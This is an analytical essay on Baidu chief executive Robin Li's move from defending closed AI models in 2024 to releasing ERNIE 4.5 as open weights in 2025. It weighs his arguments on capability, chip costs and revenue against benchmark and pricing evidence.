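# Robin Li's change of position on open-source AI models

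## Open and closed models, and Baidu's choice in 2023

Robin Li is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. Through 2024, Li argued that AI models that developers keep to themselves would stay stronger and cheaper to run than models anyone can download. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese startup DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with a downloadable model, Baidu announced that it would release its own ERNIE 4.5 models in the same way, and it did so on 30 June. Silicon UK, in *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*, called this "a major shift of strategy". How major it was depends a good deal on what "open" means, because the word has several meanings when applied to AI models.

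### What a developer can release

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A developer can share any combination of the weights, the deployment code that runs them, the training code and the training data. A licence sets what the recipient may do with them.

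Users without a model's weights can use it through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines, usually for a per-token fee. Customers can build products this way, but the developer chooses which version of the model runs and what it costs.

A user who has a model's weights and deployment code can run it on their own machines, keep their data there, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a task. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) describes Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province who judged closed models too expensive and too risky. By the end of 2023, Liu was running a design system on Qwen-72B, a downloadable model from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. The licence can still restrict such a user. Meta's Llama 2 was free to download in 2023, but a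 company with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta, according to Confino's *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (2023).

Training code and data, by contrast, let an outsider check what went into the model and try to build a similar one.

The digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) have proposed names for the usual combinations:

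| What the developer releases | What a user can do | G7 name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app or API only | Send requests and build on the answers | none (closed) | ERNIE Bot in 2023 |
| Weights and deployment code, with limits on use | Run and fine-tune the model within those limits | Weights Available AI | Llama 2 |
| Weights and deployment code under an open-source licence | Run, fine-tune and pass on the model for any purpose | Open Weights AI | Mistral 7B |
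| The same, plus training code and either the training data or a full description of it | Study how the developer made the model and try to build an equivalent | Open Source AI (with Open Data, if all the data is there) | Models from the Allen Institute for AI |

Few developers reach the bottom row, open-source AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) credits the Allen Institute with fully open models, but when the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 68 models by the G7's categories, none qualified as open-source AI. RedMonk classed 28 as closed and put 20 in each of the two middle rows. DeepSeek arguably came closest, having published some of its training code but not the full pipeline.

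Li and most of the press nonetheless call any model with downloadable weights "open source", which is ordinary usage in China. Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong (2025), in *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, divide open-source models into fully and partly open ones, and put Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in the second group because their training data is secret. From here on, an open model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whatever else the developer withholds, and a closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Llama 2 is open in this sense, though neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, recognises it as open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not calling Llama models open source, which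 are their restrictive licences and the lack of training code.

### Why open weights are not like Linux

The phrase "open source" comes from software such as Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone may read. A programmer who wants Linux to behave differently can edit the relevant lines and run a compiler, which turns the source code into a working program. Anyone who has the source code can therefore build the program, check how it works and alter it.

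A training run computes a model's weights from data, and the resulting file contains only numbers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, say that source code used to mean the complete blueprint, whereas open weights are "only the finished artifact". According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), even a developer who discloses all 17 components on the checklist of the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading releases, cannot guarantee that someone who repeats the training will get identical weights.

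Cost is the other big difference. A volunteer can improve Linux on an ordinary computer, but Tan and colleagues note that training a modern model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, and that serving one to many users needs a standing supply of chips. Improvements are also harder to return to the shared model. A fix to Linux can go into the common code, but what people type into a copy of an open model, and how they rate its answers, stays with whoever runs that copy.

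Li made a version of this argument in an internal speech on 11 April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports that he said models differ from Linux and Android because users cannot see changes in the parameters. Li also said of Llama that "the main developer is Meta, and it is not a co-developed product", which seems right. His remark about parameters is wrong if taken literally, since anyone who downloads two versions can compare the numbers. TechNode's *Open source models make little sense says Baidu CEO* (2024) has a more plausible wording, that it is hard to understand "why the parameters are the way they are".

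Li's contrast with Linux is a good reason to doubt that a crowd of volunteers will improve an open model, but a much weaker reason for a customer to avoid one. The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI by four freedoms: to use a system, study it, modify it and share it. For studying a system, weights alone are a poor substitute for source code, so the definition also requires the full training code and a detailed account of the data. Some developers of Debian, a version of Linux with strict rules on what it will distribute, would require the data itself, and so would reject most models that meet the definition, because their makers cannot share it. Weights are more useful for modifying a model. In the FAQ to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative denies that training data is equivalent to source code, since practitioners do not necessarily work from it when they alter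 a trained model. They can fine-tune the weights instead. A business deciding whether to download a model or rent one mainly wants to run and adapt it, and the weights and a permissive licence are mostly enough for that.

### Baidu's open software and its closed chatbot

Baidu's choice did not come from hostility to open software. On 1 September 2016 Baidu (2016) announced that it would publish PaddlePaddle, the software its own engineers used to specify and train models for advertising, search ranking and machine translation. It released the code under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change it, including commercially. When Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 nine years later, TechTarget's *Baidu makes foundation model Ernie 4.5 open source* described the step as "on brand", with PaddlePaddle as the precedent.

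Baidu had even given away early versions of ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), its family of language models. These were research systems for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE 2.0*, reported beating BERT and XLNet, two leading American models of the time, on 16 tasks. They listed the fine-tuning code and the models trained on English text as released on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not the training data, some of which came from the logs of a commercial search engine. The early ERNIE was therefore open in roughly the way that Llama and DeepSeek's models were later. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) distinguishes ERNIE 1.0 and 2.0, which Baidu opened, from the later commercial models, which it offered through an API.

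The change came with ERNIE Bot, the chatbot Baidu launched on 16 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users needed an invitation code. Companies could apply for the API through Baidu's cloud business, and Baidu (2023) reported more than 30,000 applications in the first two hours. Li also promised "privatized deployment", which normally means installing the system on a customer's own premises. This also counts as closed, because the customer still buys the system from Baidu under contract.

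At the launch, Li predicted three kinds of business around large models: cloud companies renting out models, firms fine-tuning models for particular industries, and firms building applications on top of them. Baidu intended to be in at least the first. Li also expected user feedback, developers' requests and new versions of the model to reinforce one another. A closed model suits that plan because the requests pass through the model developer's own machines.

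Li explained the decision publicly only a year later, in the April 2024 speech. The Chinese outlet Kuai Technology reported the explanation on 12 April, and *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a post by the user tidb狂热爱好者 on a database company's forum, relayed it. The post's English text is a machine translation, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the substance is clear enough. Baidu's leaders had argued intensely over whether to open the model. They decided against it because they were sure the market would have more than one open model anyway, in which case one more from Baidu "doesn't make much difference".

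This argument is incomplete. Li added that one fewer open model would make little difference either, and if both claims are true, the market's needs give Baidu no reason to open the model or to keep it closed. In the same speech, Li gave a separate reason for keeping it closed, that closed models have a real business model, which belongs with the rest of the 2024 case. Another possible reason is that a release cannot be undone. *AI openness*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that a developer effectively loses control over how people use a model once its weights are released. A company in doubt can keep a model closed and open it later, as Baidu eventually did, but it can't do the reverse.

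The effect of releasing an open model also depends on its quality. Another middling one would indeed have changed little in 2023, but the best open model in China would have changed more, and Baidu was then presenting ERNIE as a rival to the best models in the world.

### Few models, many applications

Li's forecast about the number of open models came true within months. By November 2023, Meta had released Llama 2 and Alibaba had opened a model to compete with it. Both companies had other ways to gain from models they gave away. Alibaba rents out computing power, and a company that downloads a model needs chips to run it. Caixin reports that Alibaba's open strategy served partly to promote its cloud services and ModelScope, a site it had started in November 2022 where developers can find and deploy models. Meta did not host models for paying customers, so it had little API revenue to lose.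 Baidu had more to lose than Meta because it was selling access to ERNIE, and an open ERNIE would have competed with that. But Baidu also had a cloud business, so it could have opened its model for the same reasons as Alibaba.

At an event in Shenzhen in November 2023, Li complained that there were too many foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build) and called their constant redevelopment "an enormous waste of social resources". The Chinese wording, in Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费*, is blunter: the country needed AI applications on the order of a million, but it did not need 100 large models. China already had more than 200, according to TMTPOST's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, and Li said that many of them saw little use. He compared large models to operating systems, where developers of every sort depend on only a few. His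 precedent was smartphones, which became cheap and common before companies such as Uber built on them.

If a hundred companies each train a foundation model, each pays for chips, data and engineers, and most of the models end up with similar abilities. If three or four companies train models and the rest use them through an API, the country pays for training only three or four times, and the fees for using the models cover the cost. This is an argument for a few shared commercial models, and Baidu hoped to own one of them. It had released ERNIE 4.0 only a month before, as Confino noted with some irony.

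But companies can also avoid training their own foundation models by downloading an open one such as Llama 2. The waste Li described is therefore a reason to have few foundation models, whether open or closed. Some of the duplication may also have been worthwhile, because nobody could know in advance which developer would find a better or cheaper method. The model that did most to overturn Li's position in 2025 came from another Chinese company that had trained its own.

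Li's answer to the point about downloads surfaced much later and concerns Baidu itself. Liu (2026), in *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑*, reports a talk of 12 November 2026 in which Li recalled that, when large models were new, Baidu's engineers were keen to fine-tune open ones for their own products. The results were good at first, but the underlying models improved and the fine-tuned versions soon fell behind. By this account, sharing a base model had moved the duplication to fine-tuning instead of ending it, since each team had to redo its work with every new release. A team that fine-tunes a closed model through an API would have much the same problem, so the story is better evidence against scattered effort than against open weights. Baidu responded by forbidding its business units to train their own models and giving the job to a single department.

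## Li's case for closed models in 2024, and the replies

Li argued against open models at least four times in 2024. The first was in the internal speech of 11 April, in which he also explained the decision to keep ERNIE closed. On 16 April, at Baidu's Create developer conference, he predicted that open models would fall further behind. He made the case again on 4 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He made it most fully in another internal speech, which Sina Technology obtained on 11 September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) gives that speech in English.

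Li argued that closed models are more capable and cost less to run, that outsiders cannot improve an open model the way they improve Linux, and that only closed models earn the money that pays for computing power and talent. Capability and cost matter to a customer choosing a model, while revenue matters to a company deciding whether to release one, so Li could be right about Baidu's interests and wrong about its customers', or the reverse.

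Li's case for closed models was about business use. According to 新浪科技's *Li Yanhong* (2024), he granted in July that open models have value in academic research and teaching, where people can use them to study how large models work.

### Which models are stronger

In April Li said that the best foundation models in both China and the United States were closed, and that the open ones were often small and unproven at scale, as Liu reported. This seems accurate for that month. The research firm SemiAnalysis later averaged scores on four benchmarks, with the best result of each era set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the largest Llama 2 scored 39.9. Open models did not close the gap by this measure until July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

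At a Harvard forum in April, Zhou Hongyi, the chief executive of the Chinese security company 360, dismissed claims that open models are inferior as "nonsense". Caixin reports that many took the remark as a reply to Li. If Zhou meant the rankings at the time, the evidence was against him. Li's forecast that the closed models' lead would grow was much easier to dispute.

Li also argued in July that an open model is weaker than a closed one with a similar number of parameters, so it has to be larger to catch up, which makes it slower and more expensive to run (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). At the Create conference, he had offered as evidence Baidu's own small models, which were derived from ERNIE 4.0 and which he said clearly beat open models of the same size. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024) calls the method "dimensionality reduction", which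 probably covers techniques such as distillation, where a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one.

This is a good reason for a company to have a strong large model, but it gives little reason to think that openness makes a model weaker. Publishing ERNIE 4.0's weights would not have altered them, so the model would have been just as strong for its size, and anyone with a large open model can shrink it in much the same way. As a practical example, Li said that a Baidu project for writing novels had moved from an open model to a lightweight one and then to ERNIE 4.0, and that the output became much more usable. But ERNIE 4.0 was Baidu's flagship, so the improvement may have come from using a bigger and newer model rather than a closed one.

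A more plausible reason for the strongest models to be closed is commercial, because the company with the best model has the most to lose by giving it away. That would keep the best models closed, but it does not imply Li's April prediction that the others would fall further and further behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tested something close to this prediction. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on one fixed index to when the open weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. The lags vary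 a lot, but they don't show the steady widening that Li expected.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind by then, and the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Raschka points out that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best model in existence could be larger.

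Other measures show a somewhat larger gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, found that open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private tests. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

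In September 2024, Li warned that developers prepare their models for published tests, so scores converge while a significant gap remains in actual use. He said he did not let Baidu's engineers compete for rankings. The difference between public and private tests fits that warning. Closed models' lead is therefore real, and public scores probably understate it, but Li's forecast that open models would "increasingly lag" was a poor one for 2024, when the gap shrank. By December, SemiAnalysis's figures put DeepSeek V3 nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 to 95.5.

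None of this makes any particular closed model a good choice. In a ranking for 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models hold the top four places and open models the next four. A customer who picked a closed model from outside the top four could have downloaded a better one. Likewise, a Chinese company in 2024 was choosing between ERNIE and Qwen, and it could learn very little about which to use from the fact that OpenAI's best model was closed.

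### Busy chips and idle chips

TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* reports that in July 2024 Li called open models an "intellectual tax" and claimed that closed models such as ERNIE Bot and ChatGPT were more powerful and cheaper. The phrase is almost certainly a translation of 智商税 (literally "IQ tax"), slang for money people lose through poor buying decisions. Open models are free to download, so the criticism makes little sense unless using them costs money later.

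Li focused on the cost of chips. In the September speech he said that closed models should be called commercial models, because many customers share the same machines and the cost of research. A company that downloads an open model must find its own chips and pay for them even when no one is sending requests. Li asked of open models, "If no one is using it, how is the cost shared?" He said that ERNIE's chips were doing useful work over 90% of the time.

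Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, rents for $2 an hour and can process up to 3.6 million tokens in that time. The cost per million tokens is $2 divided by the number of millions of tokens it actually processes in the hour.

| Utilisation | Tokens processed per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.24 million | $0.62 |
| 30% | 1.08 million | $1.85 |
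| 9% | 0.324 million | $6.17 |

The same model on the same chip costs ten times as much per token at 9% utilization as at 90%. Even an office that kept the chip completely busy for a 40-hour week, but left it idle at night and at weekends, would reach only 24%.

Li also cited ERNIE's traffic, which Wallstreetcn's English text of the speech gives as over 6 billion calls a day. That figure is probably wrong. Li had given a figure of over 500 million in July, and Baidu reported 1.65 billion for December 2024. Six billion in September would mean a twelvefold rise in ten weeks, followed by a fall of almost three-quarters by December. Chinese uses 亿 (100 million) as a unit for large numbers, so Li most likely said 6亿, or 600 million.

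Li's point about idle chips is sound, but it is an argument for sharing machines, which does not require secret weights. A cloud company can run an open model on its own chips and sell access by the token to thousands of customers, and with enough customers its chips will be as busy as Baidu's. Baidu was in this business itself. Caixin notes that its development platform offered open models as well as closed ones. Li presented his argument as a comparison of closed and open models, but he was comparing renting a model with running one alone. His point about research costs is weaker still, because customers of a closed model share those costs through the price they pay, while someone who downloads an open model pays none of them.

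Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, written for MIT's Sloan business school, describes a study of what customers pay for hosted models. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology tracked daily use from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers through one interface. They combined this data with benchmark results and user ratings.

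Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The article describes closed models as six times as expensive, but by its prices they are about eight times as expensive. Closed models still handled close to 80% of the tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier.

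Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70% by switching to open models that scored higher on benchmarks than the closed ones they were using. Their estimate that the whole industry could save about $25 billion a year is much less reliable, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models and the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software.

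At these prices, the hypothetical GPU would have to run at about 30% of capacity to match the cost of the average closed model, and its cost would stay above 23 cents even at full capacity. These figures support Li's advice against buying chips for light use. But the cheap alternative, at least on OpenRouter in 2025, was usually an open model running on someone else's machines.

There are exceptions. In April 2025, Baidu priced ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, whose weights it had not released, at 40% of the price of DeepSeek V3, according to TMTPost. Prices also don't always reflect costs, since a developer can charge a large markup or sell at a loss.

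The 80% share held by closed models partly fits an argument Li made in September 2024, when he said that a company that always stayed six months ahead of its competitors might hold 70% of the market. He had a single company in mind, and the closed share on OpenRouter is split among several, but customers do seem to pay a lot for a short lead. Nagle says customers also stay because they have built systems around a closed model and would find it costly to move, or because they have concerns about reliability, security or regulation. Nagle considers other reasons mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model exposes private data.

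Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the Chinese internet company Cheetah Mobile, applied the same insult to closed models at the July conference. TMTPost quotes him calling paid ones a "stupid tax", probably a different translation of the same slang. He described companies that spend millions a year on fees for a showpiece their employees cannot use. Fu conceded that closed models might be slightly better and that no open model had matched GPT-4 overall, but said that open ones were good enough for his clients' specific tasks.

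Like Li, Fu had a commercial interest, because Cheetah Mobile was moving into custom AI applications for businesses. The two men also described much the same waste. A company with idle chips and a company with an unused subscription are both paying for capacity they don't need, and neither problem has much to do with who holds the model's weights.

### Improving a model together

By July Li had added detail to his contrast between open models and Linux. People who download a model get "a bunch of parameters", he said, and still have to fine-tune it and make it safe. They don't know what data went into it or in what proportions, so they cannot build on it as programmers build on shared code. Once they modify it, they have a standalone model that doesn't benefit from later upgrades to the original and cannot share computing power with other users.

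Liu reported that Baidu's own fine-tuned models had soon fallen behind, which supports the complaint about upgrades. But a company that has thoroughly tested a model for one task may not want a new version that behaves differently, and with its own copy it can decide when to switch.

The claim about computing power is too strong. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small additional file. A host can then keep one copy of the base model in memory and serve many customers' versions from it.

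Fu replied that "many hands make light work". He said that researchers and small companies that use open models create a huge network of feedback, like an army of ants, and that open-source work had already been strong in speech recognition. This doesn't quite answer Li's objection, because these users are not all working on the same model. But they can publish their own methods, tools and models, which other developers learn from. A research head at a leading Chinese company told the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, in *百度，站在十字路口* (2026), that open-source strategies had been key to the industry's fast progress over the previous two years. That is one anonymous opinion, but it describes a kind of collaboration that Li's comparison with Linux leaves out, in which companies learn from each other's releases without editing the same files.

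Feedback from ordinary users is a better argument for Li's side, since most of it never reaches the developer of an open model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed developers could come to dominate, possibly by training directly on user feedback. If that happens, closed models' lead could start to widen after all, for a reason similar to the one Baidu gave when it launched ERNIE Bot.

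### Who pays for the next model

The most candid of Li's four arguments was about revenue. He said in April that being closed allowed Baidu to make money, and that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent" (TechNode's translation). Training is expensive and the chips wear out or go out of date, so a company that earns nothing from one model will struggle to pay for the next. Interconnects makes a similar point about the industry in 2026, that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability.

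Baidu's results for 2024 partly fit Li's view. The reporter Li Dan (2025) noted that its revenue from generative AI nearly tripled that year, while ERNIE was closed. In the fourth quarter, its AI cloud revenue grew 26%, although its advertising revenue fell 7% and its total revenue fell 1%. But a cloud business rents out computing power and sells access to models, so the growth doesn't show how much Baidu would have lost by publishing ERNIE's weights.

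Alibaba, which had a cloud business to promote, was the obvious counterexample. It gave developers free computing power, and by mid-2024 its ModelScope site offered more than 4,000 models and had 4.4 million developers, according to Caixin. Alibaba risks customers running the free model on a rival's servers or buying their own. Smaller companies found other ways to earn money from open models. Chen Ran, formerly of GitLab China, started OpenCSG, which provides tools for developing and deploying models and a marketplace for computing power. It had over 500,000 registered users after about four months.

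The users in Caixin's article show why free models attracted people. Liu Ming, the designer in Zhejiang, found that Qwen-72B matched the accuracy of closed models. Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, led the team that built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological assessment and counselling. After weighing the costs and privacy risks of closed models, the team chose open ones from Alibaba, the startup Baichuan, and a group that included SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Privacy is especially important here because people tell a counselling service things they would not want passed to another company. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the startup 01.AI, gave similar reasons in a 2025 account of an interview with Bloomberg. He said that building on open models lets 01.AI spend less on development and lets its business customers keep control of their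 data.

These cases are a strong reply to Li's claim that open models have no advantage in business. They are a weaker reply to his argument about revenue, because people who run Qwen on their own chips pay Alibaba nothing for it. Alibaba's approach therefore depends on enough other developers renting its servers.

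## The reasons Li gave for opening ERNIE in 2025

### What DeepSeek released

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, another downloadable model it had released less than a month earlier.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. It first made a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and jumped between languages, so for R1, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. It then had the model produce many answers, kept the better ones, and trained the model on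 them along with material that involved no reasoning, so that it would also write well. DeepSeek finished with another round of reinforcement learning, intended to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

Other developers could try DeepSeek's method on their own models, even without its training data. That gave them more than the "bunch of parameters" Li had said people get when they download a model.

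R1 came out months after the first closed model with the same score, so it was consistent with Li's claim that the strongest models were closed. But it greatly weakened his forecast that open models would fall further behind, and it showed that a customer could give up fairly little by choosing an open model.

DeepSeek's reputation for low cost rested on two numbers. The first was the roughly $6 million it reportedly cost to train V3, which covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries. If strong models are cheap to train, a company needs less income to pay for the next one, which weakens Li's argument about revenue. The second was the price of using R1. VentureBeat gives it as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5, a closed model that OpenAI released in February. GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive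 even for a closed model, so the comparison overstates R1's price advantage over closed models in general. Still, after January it was hard to argue that open models generally cost more to use.

### From Dubai to the launch of ERNIE 4.5

Li discussed DeepSeek on 11 February at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He had once thought it unlikely that another company like OpenAI would emerge from China, but now said that nobody knows when or where innovations will come from, according to *Baidu pushes for more AI spend despite DeepSeek’s success* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Business Day. He also said that if a developer opens a model, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it", which spreads the technology faster. Reuters took this as an apparent softening of his stance on closed models.

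In 2025, Li still said that developing AI required heavy investment, as he had stressed in 2024. Zhang, in *‘Innovation Can't Be Planned,’ Baidu's Robin Li Says*, reports his estimate that inference costs had fallen by more than 90% in a year. But Li told the same audience that building a model smarter than everyone else's takes more computing power, and that "you just cannot stop investing", as Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*.

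On 13 February Baidu said that its chatbot would be free for all users from 1 April. Lim's *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (2025) places this decision in the middle of a Chinese price war. On 14 February Baidu promised to make the ERNIE 4.5 series open source from 30 June. Li explained both decisions to investors on 18 February. Baidu had not yet launched ERNIE 4.5 in February, although some reports describe it as already open then.

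Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 on 16 March, together with its reasoning model X1. Customers could use ERNIE 4.5 through the chatbot and an API but could not download it. Baidu also made the chatbot free that day, about two weeks early, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody else could host ERNIE 4.5 for the next three and a half months, so Baidu had no competition in selling access to it. Baidu may have delayed the open release for this reason, or it may have needed the time to prepare.

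### What Li told investors

On the February call, Citigroup analyst Alicia Yap asked why Baidu had chosen the open release and the free chatbot. According to the transcript, *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people want to try an open model out of curiosity. He said ERNIE 4.5 would be Baidu's best model yet, and he wanted users and customers to be able to try it more easily than before. He added that the decision reflected deep confidence in Baidu's technology.

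The claim about adoption is plausible, but DeepSeek's popularity is hard to attribute to openness alone. R1 was also very good and very cheap, and DeepSeek let people use it in a free chatbot. Llama and Qwen had been open since 2023 without causing anything like the same public excitement. Openness probably did more to attract developers, who could build on the model, than ordinary users, most of whom never download any weights. Li's word "best" also matters, since few people would be curious about another mediocre open model.

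ERNIE's rapid growth while it was closed also complicates the argument. Li said that daily API calls had risen 33-fold in a year, from 50 million to 1.65 billion. The total seems to include calls from Baidu's own products, because Baidu reported the growth in external calls separately, but those external calls still nearly tripled in a single quarter. Li attributed this growth to businesses finding ERNIE useful and to falling prices, which implies that a closed model could spread quickly if it was cheap enough.

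Making ERNIE easier to try is a weak reason to publish its weights. Few people own machines that can run a large model, and everyone else can try ERNIE much more easily through a free chatbot. Li made a similar point about the chatbot, saying that users could compare ERNIE with free rivals on equal terms. Downloadable weights mainly help businesses that want privacy or independence. In 2024, Li had told these same customers that open models were an IQ tax.

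Li's appeal to confidence is harder to understand. A company with a clear technical lead normally has the most to lose by giving its model away, and Li admitted in the same answer that ERNIE had not had a major upgrade since October 2023. Confidence could still be a reason to open a model if Baidu expected to have a better one ready before competitors gained much from the free one, but Li didn't say so. He may have wanted to reassure investors who would otherwise see the release as a sign that Baidu could no longer charge for ERNIE.

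Li then stressed what he called "one crucial point", that open and closed models alike become valuable only when they solve real problems at scale. He had said much the same in July 2024, when he told developers to worry less about models and more about applications. He had also insisted then that closed models were the better choice for those applications, a claim he did not repeat in February 2025.

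### Li's criticism of DeepSeek

Li was much less complimentary about DeepSeek on 25 April, at Baidu's Create conference in Wuhan, where the company launched ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo. TMTPost reports that he first granted that "DeepSeek has made breakthroughs". According to DIGITIMES, he then called it "slow and expensive" compared with other mainstream Chinese models. He said it handled only text, while Baidu's cloud customers increasingly wanted models that could also work with images, audio and video. He also said it often hallucinated, stating invented facts as if they were true. OODA Loop's *Baidu founder highlights ‘shrinking’ demand for DeepSeek’s text-based AI* quotes him as saying that "the market for text models is shrinking".

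The complaint about price is easy to check against Baidu's own models. These are the API prices that VentureBeat gave in March, with the April price of X1 Turbo from The Decoder:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE X1 Turbo | $0.14 | $0.55 |
| ERNIE X1 | $0.28 | $1.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | $0.55 | $2.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |

X1 Turbo cost a quarter as much as R1, but R1 had only recently become "expensive" by comparison. Less than six weeks earlier, Baidu had launched its flagship at almost exactly R1's price. Other companies also host R1, so people can use it at prices other than DeepSeek's.

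Baidu was one of those hosts. Its cloud platform offered V3 and R1 by the time of the February call, and by March Baidu had built R1 into its search engine. Baidu is unlikely to have put R1 into its most important product if it thought the model too unreliable to use, so the criticism was probably in part a sales pitch for the two new models. Even so, a company can reasonably sell a competitor's product while telling customers that its own is better.

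In July 2024, Li had argued that open models are slow and expensive because they need more parameters to match closed ones. In April 2025 he made nearly the same complaints about a single competitor, but the reports of the speech don't have him blaming its open weights. He could hardly have criticized openness when ERNIE 4.5 was due to open in two months. Li had stopped treating openness as a defect, at least in public, but he had not come to admire the best-known open model.

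### What became of the earlier arguments

Li does not seem to have publicly withdrawn any of his four arguments from 2024 or explained what was wrong with them. His 2025 statements affect each argument differently.

Li's February answer comes closest to reversing his 2023 judgement that the market would have enough open models without Baidu's. By that reasoning, Baidu had even less cause to add another in 2025, when the market had many more. But Li was now considering whether ERNIE needed the attention that an open release would bring, rather than whether the market needed an open ERNIE. DeepSeek had shown that a latecomer to a crowded market could still attract a great deal of attention.

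Li implicitly retreated from his earlier position on capability. He promised to open the best model Baidu had ever made, which implies that "the best models" need not be closed. That is hard to reconcile with what he had said about closed models in April 2024.

Li didn't return to the cost of idle chips on the call, but the case for his advice to share machines grew stronger as models became more efficient. In the earlier example, a GPU rents for $2 an hour. If better software lets it process ten times as many tokens, a cloud company that keeps it busy pays a tenth as much for each token. A small firm with its own GPU and the same few requests still pays $2 an hour, so its cost per token doesn't fall unless it can switch to a cheaper chip. But the shared machines could just as well run an open model, and on Baidu's own cloud they now ran DeepSeek.

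For Baidu, revenue had been the best of the 2024 arguments, and Li did not explain how the company would fund its next model if customers could download this one for free. In another answer on the call, an executive said that customers who used models through Baidu's API platform had tended to spend more on its other cloud services afterwards. Li Dan (2025), in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*, attributes other remarks from the same answer to Dou Shen, the head of the cloud business. If that spending pattern holds, wider adoption can replace some of the income from selling access to ERNIE, much as Alibaba hoped with Qwen.

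Adoption is therefore partly an answer to the old worry about money and partly a new consideration. The evidence for it is thin, because the customers in question were already using Baidu's platform, and a growing company may buy more of everything. Like Alibaba, Baidu would also risk customers running the free model on a rival's servers.

Li still held that open models are not really open source. In a November 2025 interview, published by Campbell (2026) in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, he was asked why Baidu thought open source was best. He said that opening a model gets it more attention and makes people more willing to try it. He then said that "open weight" was the more exact term, because outsiders don't have the training data and so can't replicate the developer's work. He had made a similar complaint in July 2024, but now it applied to Baidu's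 own release.

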